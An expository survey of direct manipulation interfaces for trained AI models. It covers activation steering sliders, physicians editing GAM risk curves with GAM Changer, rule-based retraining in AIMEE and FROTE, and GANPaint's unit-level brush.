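# Direct manipulation interfaces for steering and editing trained AI models

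## What it means to manipulate a trained model directly

Direct manipulation interfaces let a person change how a trained AI model behaves by adjusting the model itself with a slider, curve, brush or switch, without retraining it. The more familiar ways to change an AI system's behaviour are to ask it for something different or to train it again.

If a chatbot writes too stiffly, its user can ask it to be less formal. The request adds text to the input without changing the model, and its effect depends on how the model responds to those words. The developer can instead train the model further on relaxed replies, but this takes time and computing power and changes the chatbot for everyone who uses it. With a slider, software adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's intermediate results while it computes a reply, and the slider controls the pattern's strength. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors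 Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports that a formality pattern at a strength of +16 made a model drop its contractions, adopt letter-writing conventions and produce the line "I am writing to extend a warm invitation". Carried over to image generation, the pattern produced suits, dress shoes, neatly stacked laundry and a plainly typeset menu. A negative strength pushes the output towards informality.

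### An idea from the early 1980s

In *Direct Manipulation* (1983), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman asked why a few programs delighted their users while most met with grudging acceptance or worse. He found that the programs people enjoyed, including full-screen text editors, the spreadsheet VisiCalc and video games, shared the same traits. The object of interest stays visible. The user acts on it physically or presses a labelled button instead of learning a command language. Each operation is quick, small and reversible, and its effect shows at once. He added that beginners should be able to do something useful with very little knowledge and learn the rest later.

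Shneiderman's favourite example of direct manipulation was driving. To go left, the driver turns the wheel left, watches the scene change through the windscreen and adjusts. Shneiderman asked his readers to imagine typing LEFT 30 DEGREES instead, and then typing a second command to find out where the car was.

In *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985) trace the style back to Sketchpad, Ivan Sutherland's 1963 drawing program, and try to explain why it feels direct. They describe a gulf of execution, between what a person wants and the actions the machine accepts, and a gulf of evaluation, between what the machine displays and the person's judgement of whether they got what they wanted. Their example is an operator who wants to control how fast the water in a tank rises. With a gauge of the current level, the operator has to watch for a while and calculate the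 rate mentally, but a gauge of the rate can be read at a glance.

Both gaps appear in a chat window. Someone who wants a slightly plainer explanation has to say in words how much plainer it should be, then read the whole new answer to learn whether the request worked.

Hutchins and colleagues also contrast two metaphors for an interface, a conversation and a "model world". In a conversation, a person can refer to what someone said earlier but cannot operate on it. In a model world, the image of a file on the screen serves as the file, so manipulating the image manipulates the file. Prompting fits the conversation metaphor. A slider looks like part of a model world, but whether it is depends on the mechanism behind it.

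In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) gave 16 people a chatbot with a five-level slider for the complexity of its answers. An ordinary prompt behind the slider told the model to write five versions, for readers ranging from a college student to a senior researcher. Thirteen of the 16 liked the flexibility, though ten wanted the levels to differ more. The researchers then tested several models on 98 scientific questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of them on jargon, increased the share of unfamiliar words at every step up the scale for only 46% of the questions. Between levels four and five it did so 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Newer models may well space the levels better, but the slider would still only select among texts that the model had written in response to a prompt. It therefore narrows the gulf of execution without changing anything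 inside the model. A fair comparison of sliders with prompting also has to use the same model for both, as *DimSteer* (2026) does.

Hutchins and colleagues had reservations about direct manipulation. They point out that scripts are better for repetitive tasks, and that dragging objects makes the user responsible for precision. Without conversation, users also can't describe what they want. A single formality slider, for example, cannot express "formal with the client, relaxed with my sister".

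### Why a neural network offers no obvious handles

A file icon works because programmers designed the system to have files, but the working parts of a neural network form during training without anyone choosing them. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need only design the training process, and that they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

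Researchers first tried manipulating the visible parts of a network. The smallest is the neuron, which takes in many numbers and puts out one. Single neurons turned out to respond to several different things, a property called polysemanticity, so changing one neuron may well alter several behaviours at once. Attention heads, which carry information between the words of a text, have the same problem, and whole layers are too coarse. One explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, the hypothesis that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, provided that each feature is rarely active.

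Researchers usually manipulate directions in a model's internal state. The state of a language model at some point in its computation is a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept such as formality corresponds to a direction in that space, the intensity of the concept corresponds to distance along that direction, and combining concepts corresponds to adding their directions. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all concepts work this way, from a weak version, that some do. The strong version is false for at least some models, but the weak version has decent support, partly because steering along such directions works as often as it does. Any slider for a concept therefore assumes that this particular concept corresponds to a direction,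 and that assumption can be wrong however well the slider is made.

Catalogues of directions are also incomplete. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. When researchers replaced GPT-4's internal state with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features, it predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute, which shows that the dictionary had missed information GPT-4 uses.

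Designers can also build controls into a model from the start. *Visual Interaction with Deep Learning Models through Collaborative Semantic Inference* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and colleagues, 2019) calls these controls hooks. An observer of an ordinary network can predict its output but not how it will get there, whereas a hook shows the user how and lets them change it. In a summarising system, for instance, the hook can be the choice of which source words matter enough to go into the summary. One network predicts that choice and a second writes the summary from it, so a user can see the choice and overrule it. The user can also edit the summary and have the system compute which choices would have produced the edited version. This approach requires designing the model around its hooks, and most existing models have none.

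### Parameters, activations and the steering equation

A trained network's parameters, also called weights, are the numbers set during training. They stay the same for every input until someone changes them. Activations are the temporary results the network computes while turning an input into an output. In the formula 3 × x + 1, the 3 and the 1 are parameters. When x = 2, the intermediate result, 3 × 2 = 6, is an activation.

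Steering changes activations. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) defines it as directly modifying a model's internal activations during inference, which means while the model is running. *Steering Awareness* (2025) gives the basic operation, which one can write as

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations at one point in the network, and v is the steering vector, the direction to move in. The steering strength α is the number a slider would set. The network then continues its computation with h′ in place of h.

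Two activations are enough to see how this works. To find a vector for formality, run the model on formal and informal texts and average the activations for each group. Say the formal average is (4, 1) and the informal average is (2, 2). The difference, (2, −1), points from informal towards formal. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) builds its vectors in this way, subtracting the mean activations for contrasting styles from the mean for the target style. Now a user asks a question, and the activations come out as (3, 1). With the slider at −1,

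(3, 1) + (−1) × (2, −1) = (1, 2)

and with the slider at −2 the result is (−1, 3). Put the slider back to 0 and the next computation on that input gives (3, 1) again, because the parameters never changed.

The same vector can also be used to take a reading from the activations, by multiplying the two entry by entry and adding the products: 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5. With the slider at −1 the reading is 0, and at −2 it is −5. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a similar sum, with weights learned from labelled examples, to read a property such as a user's inferred age from activations. In the toy example, the reading must fall as the slider moves down because the slider subtracts the same vector used to take the reading. Somebody still has to read the reply to find out whether it sounds less formal.

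The numbers on such a slider have no common unit either. *Steering Awareness* leaves its vectors at whatever length the raw averages produce, so the effect of a given α depends on that length. If the vector in the example is halved to (1, −0.5), a strength of −2 does what −1 did before. The same setting of +16 can therefore have different effects in different tools. The effect also depends on where the vector is added. The experiments in *Steering Awareness* add it about two-thirds of the way through the network, at the last position of the prompt, while the formula in *In-Distribution Steering* allows a different strength for each layer and each position in the text.

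### Inspecting, steering and editing

Reading the gauge inspects the model without changing it. Moving the slider steers the model, while editing changes its parameters. The formula 3 × x + 1 shows the difference between steering and editing. When x = 2, the formula gives 7. Steering might subtract 2 from the intermediate result, 3 × x, which lowers the output to 5. Changing the 3 to a 2 is an edit, and it also gives 5. But when x = 10, the original formula gives 31, the steered version gives 29, and the edited version gives 21. Two interventions can therefore have the same effect on the example the user is looking at but different effects on the next one. The edit also stays in force until somebody restores the old number.

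*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three words but distinguishes steering from editing differently. Steering generally means a continuous adjustment by degree, while editing covers precise changes and removals in both activations and parameters. Keeping "editing" for parameters is useful because people can then tell from the word whether the change outlasts the intervention.

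Huang and colleagues use their three modes of interaction as the first part of a design space, a scheme for sorting existing tools and spotting ones nobody has built. The second part is the target, the piece of the model that the tool works on: activations, components such as attention heads, circuits (small sub-networks that carry out one behaviour) or parameters. The third is the referent, what people take that piece to stand for, which may be a concept, a computation, information about the user or a behaviour. The fourth is the purpose, which may be to understand the mechanism, learn something about the world from it, support a decision, audit the model or control it. They place eleven interfaces in this space, using "edit" in their own wider sense.

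| Interface | Interaction | Target | Referent | Purpose | For lay users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN Dissect | Inspect, edit | Components | Concept | Mechanistic understanding, control | No |
| GAN Paint | Inspect, edit | Components | Concept | Control | No |
| TalkTuner | Inspect, steer | Activations | User information | Control, auditing | Yes |
| Neural Transparency | Inspect | Activations | Behaviour | Decision support | Yes |
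| Multi-Turn Neural Transparency | Inspect | Activations | Behaviour | Decision support | Yes |
| Circuit Tracer | Inspect, edit | Circuits, components | Computation, behaviour | Mechanistic understanding | No |
| Assistant Axis | Edit | Activations | Behaviour | Control, auditing | No |
| Goodfire Ember | Inspect, steer | Activations | Concept, behaviour | Control, auditing | No |
| ConceptViz | Inspect, steer | Activations | Concept | Sensemaking | No |
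| SAE Semantic Explorer | Inspect | Activations | Concept | Sensemaking | No |
| Concept Explorer | Inspect | Activations | Concept | Sensemaking | No |

Only three of the eleven interfaces in the table serve lay users, and two of those are view-only. The third, TalkTuner, shows people what a chatbot has inferred about them and is the only one that lets lay users change anything. None of the eleven acts on parameters. The table is a set of examples rather than a full survey, so the proportions should not carry much weight. The entry for GAN Paint is also debatable, since its users add and remove objects in a picture with a brush.

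However, an earlier literature review, *From Explainable to Interactive AI* (Raees, Meijerink and colleagues, 2024), also found only a handful of studies that let users modify an AI system's mechanics. Most work was limited to explaining decisions or, occasionally, letting people contest them. Researchers who studied active interaction mostly chose low-risk areas such as education, leisure and sport, and neglected healthcare and security.

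### Five questions to put to any such tool

To judge whether a tool is any good, it helps to ask what behaviour it can affect, how precisely and predictably it does so, whether the change lasts and can be undone, and who may operate the tool. Its quality can't be judged from its place in a design space.

A control can work well on one kind of output and barely affect another. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* reports a direction that steered images cleanly both ways but left free text almost unchanged. In a test where the model had to answer "above" or "below", it gave "above" a probability of 45% and "below" 12% without steering. No steering strength made "below" more likely than "above" or raised it past 16%. Swapping the order of the two words in the question affected the answer more than steering did.

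A precise intervention has few side effects, which are changes in behaviour that the person did not ask for. The same work has a direction for motion blur, and steering away from blur made the model's written descriptions calmer. Words such as "serene" and "calm" appeared 3 times without steering and 11 times at a strength of −32. A person who wanted a sharper scene would also have got a calmer one, which is a mild side effect.

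Shneiderman thought that users gain confidence because they can predict how a system will respond. He also warned that a graphic representation may mislead, because people may grasp the analogy quickly but draw wrong conclusions about what they can do with it. A slider labeled "formality" can mislead users in this way, because its designer chose the label and the direction behind it came from a particular set of texts. Huang and colleagues note that existing steering vectors carry over inconsistently to material unlike their source material, so a slider that behaves well on business letters may surprise its user on a poem.

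How long a change lasts depends mostly on whether the tool steers or edits. Steering ends when the software stops adding the vector, while an edit lasts until someone restores the old parameters from a saved copy. Undoing either one restores the model but doesn't take back its earlier output, such as an email that has already been sent.

Gehrmann and colleagues distinguish architects, who develop models, from trainers, who apply known designs in a field they know well, and end-users, who may have no idea how the model works. A control that architects can use safely may be unsafe in the hands of end-users, but restricting it to architects gives end-users no say. Raees and colleagues count an interaction with AI only if it is explicit, intentional and informed, meaning that the user starts it, stays in charge of it and understands what it will do. Giving users access to a slider therefore isn't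 enough, because they can drag it without understanding what it will do.

Controllable AI is AI whose behaviour people can understand, direct and correct. Controllability is a matter of degree. People may be able to control some aspects of a system but not others, and one group may be able to control a system that another group cannot.

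## GAM Changer: physicians redraw the curves of a risk model

GAM Changer is a browser tool that displays a prediction model as a set of curves and lets people change the model by redrawing them. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale et al., 2022) describes how machine learning researchers and physicians built the tool together and used it on a pneumonia model and a sepsis model. Redrawing a curve edits the model's parameters, so a saved change applies to every later patient.

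### A model made of separate curves

A generalized additive model, or GAM, predicts an outcome by adding up a separate contribution from each fact it has about a case. These facts, or features, might be a patient's age, temperature and medical history. The formula is

g(y) = β0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fk(xk)

Here x1 to xk are one patient's feature values. Each f is a shape function, a curve that gives the contribution of one feature at every value it can take. The intercept β0 is a fixed starting score. The link function g converts the prediction y into the units of the sum. When the outcome is yes or no, such as whether a patient dies, y is a probability and the sum is its log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that the event happens to the chance that it doesn't.

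Shape functions can be smooth curves, polynomials or neural networks, according to *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025). Those in the two medical models look like staircases. Mitchell, Ver Hoef and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning*, compare such a curve to a lookup table. The software finds the step that contains the patient's age and reads off its score. A person edits the model by changing that score.

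The model combines the contributions only by adding them, so changing the age curve doesn't change the temperature curve. Ordinary linear regression is additive too, but it gives each feature a single slope, so raising the predicted risk of people over 100 also changes it for people of 40.

The medical models learned their curves by boosting, a method that builds a prediction out of many small corrections. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026) describe the procedure in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*. The training software fits a very small decision tree to one feature, adds a fraction of the tree's output to the model, and moves on to the next feature. It may repeat this cycle thousands of times. The trees for each feature add up to one curve. The software then shifts each curve so that its average over the training data is zero, and adds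 the amount it subtracted to the intercept. A score of zero therefore means the feature neither raises nor lowers the patient's predicted risk compared with the average.

Suppose the intercept is −2.0, and a patient's age contributes +0.5, their temperature +0.3 and their asthma −0.4. The total log-odds, s, is −1.6, and the predicted risk is 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), or about 17%. If someone deletes the asthma effect by setting its score to 0, the total rises to −1.2 and the predicted risk to 23%.

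The same deletion changes other patients' predicted risk by different amounts. The risk rises from 50% to 60% for a patient whose total was 0, and from 1.8% to 2.7% for one whose total was −4. Curves are drawn in log-odds, so a user can't tell from the height of a drag how much a particular patient's probability will change.

### Redrawing a curve

A GAM Changer user loads a trained model and a sample of patients. The main view plots the curve for one feature. Drawing a box around part of the curve opens a toolbar. The user can then drag the selected steps up or down, replace them with a straight slope between the two ends (interpolation), flatten them to the level of either edge or to their average, or set them to zero to remove their effect.

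Another button makes the selected stretch monotone, meaning that it never changes direction. It uses isotonic regression, which finds the monotone sequence closest to the original scores and gives more weight to steps that cover more patients. Suppose four neighbouring age bands have risk scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, and the user wants risk never to fall with age. The first and last scores stay the same. The two middle scores both become 0.4 if the bands hold equal numbers of patients, or 0.45 if the second band holds three times as many as the third.

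After each edit, the tool recalculates the model's accuracy, which the user can check for all the loaded patients, those in the selected region, or a subgroup such as women. A second panel compares the patients in the selected region with everyone else on all the other features, listing the biggest differences first. A user editing the curve for old age might see, for example, that the edit mostly affects women. A third panel records a snapshot of the model for each edit, with the time and a written note, much as programmers record changes to code. Users can undo an edit or return to any earlier version, and they have to review and confirm every edit before saving.

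### The pneumonia model

The pneumonia model predicts a patient's risk of dying. Its training data cover 14,199 patients and 46 features. A machine learning researcher operated the tool on a video call while a physician and two other researchers watched the shared screen. The group discussed each edit before the researcher made it, and the physician supplied the medical judgement.

The model predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with a history of asthma, probably because these patients got care earlier and got more of it. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might send them home without the care that had kept their death rate low. The group deleted the effect, so the asthma curve assigned these patients an average risk. Wang and colleagues call this conservative, since one could argue that the risk should be above average.

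Whether this edit is justified depends on how the model is used. If the hospital only wanted to forecast how many patients would die under its existing care, deleting the asthma effect would make the forecast worse. The effect becomes dangerous when the prediction influences who gets treatment.

On the age curve, the predicted probability of death jumped by 4.89% between the ages of 86 and 87. The group worried that patients just below the jump would miss out on care, so they replaced the curve from 81 to 87 with a straight slope. After the age of 100, the predicted risk dropped to about that of someone 30 years younger. There were few patients that old, so a handful of unusual cases could explain the drop, or people who live that long may really be hardier. Without good evidence that they are hardier, the physicians did not want to deny them care, so they raised the curve to the level of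 slightly younger patients.

Raising it lowered accuracy by 0.0004, which is two of the 5,000 patients the tool was using to calculate accuracy. The edit affected 28 of the 5,000, and the model now wrongly classed two of those 28 as likely to die. The overall drop looks negligible mainly because the edit affected so few patients, but the new errors amount to 7% of them. The 5,000 patients came from the training data, so neither figure shows how the edited model would perform on new patients.

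### The sepsis model

A physician edited the sepsis model directly, discussing each edit with three researchers. The model learned from the records of 26,564 children. It uses seven measurements, such as temperature and blood pressure, and 83 keywords from the description of why the child came in. It was trained to predict whether a child received treatment for sepsis, so its curves reflect doctors' past decisions as well as how ill the children were.

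The temperature curve was roughly U-shaped, as the physician expected, because both fever and an abnormally low temperature are signs of severe sepsis. But it had a peak near 96°F, and the physician knew of no reason why 96°F should be more dangerous than 95°F, so they removed the peak by interpolating from 95°F to 96.5°F. Between 100°F and 104°F the curve levelled off, which made sense if children had been given drugs to bring their fever down, but it dipped between 103°F and 104°F. The physician suspected that doctors had delayed treatment while they waited to see whether those drugs worked, and flattened the dip so that the model would not underestimate these children's risk. The physician also removed several smaller dips between 104°F and 105.5°F, using the monotone tool.

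The physician worried most that a child would die because the model gave no warning when their temperature was in one of those dips. "Taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer," the physician said.

This reasoning involves values as well as medical knowledge. Very low blood pressure readings were rare in the data, and most were probably measurement errors, yet the physician raised the predicted risk for them because a false alarm seemed better than a missed case of sepsis. Wang and colleagues point out that screening for prostate cancer would call for the opposite preference, because false alarms do more harm there. Two competent physicians who agree on the facts could therefore redraw the same curve differently.

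On the curve for breathing rate, the team wanted risk to keep rising above the normal range. They used the monotone tool, which removed the dips but kept a plateau at rates typical of children with bronchiolitis or asthma, who are unlikely to need treatment for sepsis. A straight slope would also have made risk rise, but it would have erased that plateau.

Wang and colleagues planned to adapt the edited sepsis model for a large hospital and monitor it there. No results seem to have been published, so it is unknown whether the edits helped any patients.

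### Do hand edits replace evidence with opinion?

Wang and colleagues also tested the tool with seven data scientists recruited through the discussion board of a GAM software library. Four worked in finance, two in healthcare and one in media, and all built GAMs for work. Each spent about an hour with a model that predicted whether loan applicants would repay, and had a list of suggested edits they could follow or ignore. On a seven-point scale, their average ratings were 5.86 for ease of understanding, 6.14 for ease of use and 7.00 for enjoyment. The sample was small, and volunteers who already liked GAMs were likely to favor the tool. The ratings also don't measure whether the edits improved the model.

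Participants disagreed about how to edit the loan model. Its predicted chance of repayment rose as an applicant's debts went from 0% to 3% of income, levelled off, and then fell once debts passed 8%. One suggested task was to raise the score for people with very little debt. Five of the seven participants thought the low score made sense, because people without debts may have no experience of managing a loan. Two of those five raised it anyway. One argued that other features, such as the number of open accounts, would capture inexperience, and the other did not want to penalize people for having no debt. A third was uncomfortable changing the curve without asking a finance expert. A fourth kept the rise and only smoothed some small bumps.

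Two participants had doubts about editing models by hand. One thought it more "objective" to retrain a model until it learned the expected patterns. The other liked the tool but worried about abuse: "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want."

This objection is serious because a curve redrawn with a mouse may only record what somebody believed, rather than summarise evidence from thousands of records. But retraining has the same problem. The participant who preferred it normally trained several models with different settings and picked one that was accurate and had the expected trends. The result still depends on the participant's opinion, which is harder to trace this way than through a list of edits with reasons attached. Other participants already removed whole features whose curves looked wrong, sometimes on the advice of a legal team, because American lenders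 have to explain their decisions to applicants.

A better answer to the objection would be to show users how much evidence each edit goes against. Accuracy is a poor guide to this because it can stay the same when predictions change. In the earlier example, the patient's predicted risk rose from 17% to 23%, which doesn't affect accuracy if the cut-off is 50%. *The Squealer* (2026) describes a prototype with a more sensitive measure. When the user clicks on a plot to pull a fitted curve towards a new point, the program makes a noise whose pitch depends on how much worse the new curve fits the data under the original model. It measures fit by log likelihood, which falls whenever the observed data become less probable, even if no prediction crosses a cut-off. The prototype uses golf data, but the same signal could be used in a GAM editor.

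Sometimes test results give considerable evidence against an edit. Hsiao and colleagues edited a GAM that predicts where the ground will slide sideways in an earthquake, using data from Christchurch in New Zealand. The model associated very shallow groundwater with a lower risk, whereas physics suggests a higher one. Only 21 sites in the training data had water within 0.7 metres of the surface, and the ground had slid at two of them. The researchers fitted new curves to the parts of the old ones that they trusted. On test sites, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.75. The AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), fell from 0.88 to 0.80. The edits corrected 56 predictions and made 109 correct ones wrong.

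One of the predictions that the edit turned from right to wrong was for a site that shook hard without sliding, 90 metres from a river. Hsiao and colleagues argue that the original model was right for the wrong physical reason, probably because the data contain nothing about soil type, and that the edited model is physically sounder. They may be correct, but all the sites come from a single earthquake, so the test could not show whether the new curves would do better in the next one. The pneumonia group had a stronger case for its asthma edit, because the extra care given to asthma patients explains why the records would mislead a hospital, whereas Hsiao's group suspects a missing cause that it hasn't measured.

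Experts can also be wrong about which patterns are mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues edited a satellite-image model for detecting overshooting tops, which are domes of cloud that push up through the top of a thunderstorm. Its brightness curve had a strange spike among dark pixels. They first blamed shadows, but the spike came from small low clouds and other dark areas, and they flattened it after checking many training images. The model also gave high scores to dark areas with a lot of texture, which seems just as strange. Those areas were shadows that the tops cast on the cloud below, so the pattern was useful and the researchers kept it.

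They also found that too much fine-tuning by hand made the model perform worse. They recommend using only the training data for the first round of edits, then checking the result on held-out data. They also advise against basing a major edit on a single example and recommend involving a specialist in the field wherever possible. GAM Changer accepts held-out data, but in both medical cases the team loaded data from training patients, so they could not check their edits this way while editing.

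### How total is "total control"?

Wang and colleagues write that GAM Changer gives users "total control of their model's behavior". This is true in one respect, since every number that goes into a prediction appears on a chart and the user can change it. A large neural network has no such readable charts.

The simple formula omits interaction terms, each of which gives a score for a pair of features, such as age and temperature. Both medical models contained ten of these terms, which GAM Changer displays as heatmaps or similar charts. If one of them involved asthma, deleting the asthma curve would leave that part of asthma's effect in place. All the medical edits that Wang and colleagues describe changed curves for single features. In the earthquake model, the interaction between shaking and distance from the river contributed −3.7 to the riverside site's score, so Hsiao and colleagues also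 had to edit the interactions. They built a replacement for each one from the corrected curves and used it only where it differed greatly from the original.

Correlated features cause similar trouble. Suppose a model also includes wheezing, which often accompanies asthma. Training may attribute part of the benefit of early care to wheezing, say −0.1, and the rest to asthma. Deleting the asthma effect leaves the −0.1 in place, so the model still underestimates the risk for asthmatic patients who wheeze. *GAM Changer* (2021), an early account of the tool by the same team, acknowledges that correlated features and hidden common causes make a model harder to interpret, and that users can inspect and edit only one feature at a time. The panel of affected patients can show a correlation, but the user has to work out what to do about it.

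An unrecorded cause has no curve to edit, so if the pneumonia data don't include how quickly each patient got care, nobody can correct for it directly. Setting asthma's effect to zero removes a misleading number but doesn't show how dangerous pneumonia is for an asthmatic patient who gets no special attention. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about age, and would want further causal experiments to find its true effect.

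Odd shapes in a risk curve can also be clues to how doctors behave. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, a 2025 study, uses GAMs partly because they are editable and partly because boosted trees preserve sudden jumps that smoother models miss. A jump may mark the point where doctors start or stop a treatment. Smoothing it away evens out the model's predictions but also hides a practice the hospital might want to change. Even users with full control over the curve still have to find out why it has that shape.

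### Editing rules instead of curves

AIMEE, short for AI Model Explorer and Editor, changes a model less directly. According to the demonstration paper *AIMEE* (2022), it describes the model's decisions as rules that people can read and edit, then changes the training data to fit the edited rules and retrains the model. Its intended uses include loan approvals and insurance claims, where a new regulation may apply long before there are enough new cases to learn from.

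*FROTE* (Alkan, Wei and colleagues, 2022) describes an algorithm of this kind. A lender might write a rule to approve single applicants under 29 who earn more than 150,000. The software can relabel or remove old records that contradict the rule. It then generates artificial applicants who resemble real ones and satisfy the rule, adds them to the data and retrains the model. It keeps the artificial records only if the new model does better on a measure that combines agreement with the rules where they apply and accuracy everywhere else. The software repeats this process until it reaches a limit the user has set.

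The user has less exact control here than in GAM Changer, where deleting a step on a curve sets it to zero. A retrained model may still break the new rule in some cases, and its decisions about other applicants may also change. But the method works with almost any model that learns from tables of data, including ones too complicated to draw. The objection about opinion applies here too, because the user's belief enters the model as invented evidence.

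Rules make disagreements easier to spot. When two experts' rules give different answers for the same applicant, Alkan and colleagues' method requires someone to settle the conflict before retraining, by excluding the overlap from both rules, blending the two answers, or asking the experts to agree. Under this method, the data scientists who disagreed about the debt curve would have had to settle their disagreement. In 2022, GAM Changer could not yet merge edits from several people, though this was planned.

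People seem able to work with rules. Across two user studies, *AIMEE* (2023) found that the 23 participants interpreted the rules correctly, though they saw drawbacks as well as benefits.

Retraining also affects how long an edit lasts. Alkan and colleagues discuss an earlier tool that left the model unchanged and corrected its answers with a separate layer of rules. The corrections took effect immediately, but the rules could accumulate until the system became hard to maintain. Edits to a GAM don't accumulate this way, because each one replaces a number in the model. But if the hospital later retrains the model on new patients, the software will relearn every curve, and the asthma effect may well return. Somebody would then have to review the edit history and decide which changes to make again.

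## GANPaint: adding and removing objects by switching units in an image generator

GANPaint lets users add objects such as trees and doors to a computer-generated picture, or remove them, by painting over the spot with a brush. The brush switches units on or off inside the network that generates the picture, and the network redraws the scene, so the user never colours pixels directly. The units of an image generator have no labels, unlike the features in GAM Changer's risk models, which each come with a labelled curve. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, therefore first had to work out which units produce which objects.

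### How the generator builds a picture

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks that train against each other. A generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and a discriminator learns to tell such images from real photographs. Training adjusts the generator to make its images harder to detect. GANs date from 2014 and for several years produced the most realistic artificial images. Diffusion models have since largely replaced them. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, usually following a text prompt.

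Bau and colleagues used GANs that each generate one kind of scene, such as churches, kitchens or conference rooms. The generator builds the picture through a series of layers. At the fourth layer, each of 512 units has a small map with a number for every position in the scene, which shows where the unit is active. A brush for objects has to act on the middle layers, because that is where many units match objects. In a living-room generator with 14 layers, the first layer had almost no such units, layers four to seven had many, and from the tenth onwards the units matched materials, edges and colours.

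### Finding the units that make a tree

The search begins by comparing each unit's map with the finished picture. The software enlarges the map to the picture's size and keeps only the positions where the unit's activation is above a threshold. A separate segmentation network marks which pixels show a tree, a building or the sky. To score how well a unit matches trees, the software divides the area where the two overlap by the total area they cover together, a measure called intersection over union. If the unit is active over 40 pixels, trees cover 50, and 30 pixels belong to both, the total area is 60 pixels and the score is 0.5.

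One unit in a dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables, although the tables varied in colour, shape and viewpoint. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a match if it scored above 0.05 and classified more than 75% of pixels correctly, so some labels are based on a small overlap. They also asked people to describe each of the 512 units of a living-room generator in a word or two. For 201 units, at least half of the answers agreed. The software had a confident label for 154 of those, and most raters judged 149 of the labels accurate. In one of the failures, people called a unit "sofa" after seeing the 20 images that activated it most, but across 1,000 images it was mostly active on ceilings. Anyone who names a slider from a few striking examples could make the same mistake.

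A unit whose map matches trees doesn't necessarily produce them. To test this, Bau and colleagues forced sets of units off, by setting their activations to zero, or on, by setting them to the average they have where the object is present. The segmentation network then measured how much tree each version contained:

average causal effect = average tree area with the units on − average tree area with the units off

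If trees fill 30% of the picture when the units are on and 5% when they are off, the effect is 25 percentage points. The researchers divide this by the object's usual area to compare rare objects with common ones.

Most objects depend on several units, and there are more than 10^35 ways to choose 20 units out of 512, which is too many to try. The software gives every unit a setting between 0 and 1. It adjusts all the settings together to increase the causal effect, with a penalty that keeps them low, and selects the 20 units with the highest settings.

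GANPaint connects these sets of units to a brush. When the user chooses "tree" and paints a region, the program forces the tree units on at those positions and runs the remaining layers, which fill in the colour, shape and surroundings. To erase a tree, it sets the same units to zero in the painted region. This is steering, although Huang and colleagues, who define editing more broadly, class it as editing. Changing a generator's weights permanently requires a different tool.

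### Doors on churches, but not in the sky

Switching off 20 units removed most of the people, curtains and windows from conference rooms. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms, and in some scenes a similar-looking object, such as a painting, took their place. Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the training pictures almost always contain it. Conference rooms have chairs, and building codes require bedrooms to have windows. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by training a generator on bedrooms without windows.

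To add doors, the researchers switched on the same 20 door units at single positions in church scenes. Doors appeared on buildings, especially where there was already a window, and their size, angle and style suited the building. Sometimes an existing door got bigger. No door appeared in the sky or on a tree.

To find out where the added doors disappeared, the researchers traced the change through the later layers. It grew until about the twelfth layer wherever they made it, but by the fourteenth its effect was stronger near buildings than near trees or sky. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a short account of the same work, still lists as an open question how later layers suppress the door.

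This helps users who want a believable church, since a clumsy brush stroke can't easily spoil the picture. Anyone who wants a surreal one, though, will find that the tool doesn't work and see no explanation on the screen. A redrawn risk curve always takes effect as drawn, whereas the effect of a brush stroke also depends on how the later layers process it.

The same technique can repair a generator. A person looking at the ten images that most activated each unit needed about ten minutes to find 20 units that caused visible flaws. Switching them off lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. People found the repaired images more realistic than the originals 72.4% of the time, though the short account gives 79.0%. In both accounts, the test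 used images chosen for high activity in the faulty units, so the average image probably improved less.

These experiments measure what the units do, not whether people can use the brush to get what they want. Grabe and Zhu (2023), in *Hidden Layer Interaction*, also object that such tools show users only the picture, which gives them little sense of how the model produces it. In a piece of design fiction, they describe an unbuilt interface where the user opens a layer, sees images of what its neurons respond to, and turns some textures or shapes up and others down.

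### Can people learn what a slider does?

Other interfaces act on the generator's input, a list of random numbers called the latent code, from which it makes the picture. Each number can have its own slider. The sliders are easy to use if each one controls a single property, such as size or rotation, but in an entangled model every slider changes several properties at once.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduces a way to measure the difference. Participants see two pictures that the same model generated from different settings, and move sliders to turn one into the other. A percentage on the screen shows how well the pictures match. In the main experiments, participants had five sliders and had to reach 90%, but could skip to the next pair after 30 seconds.

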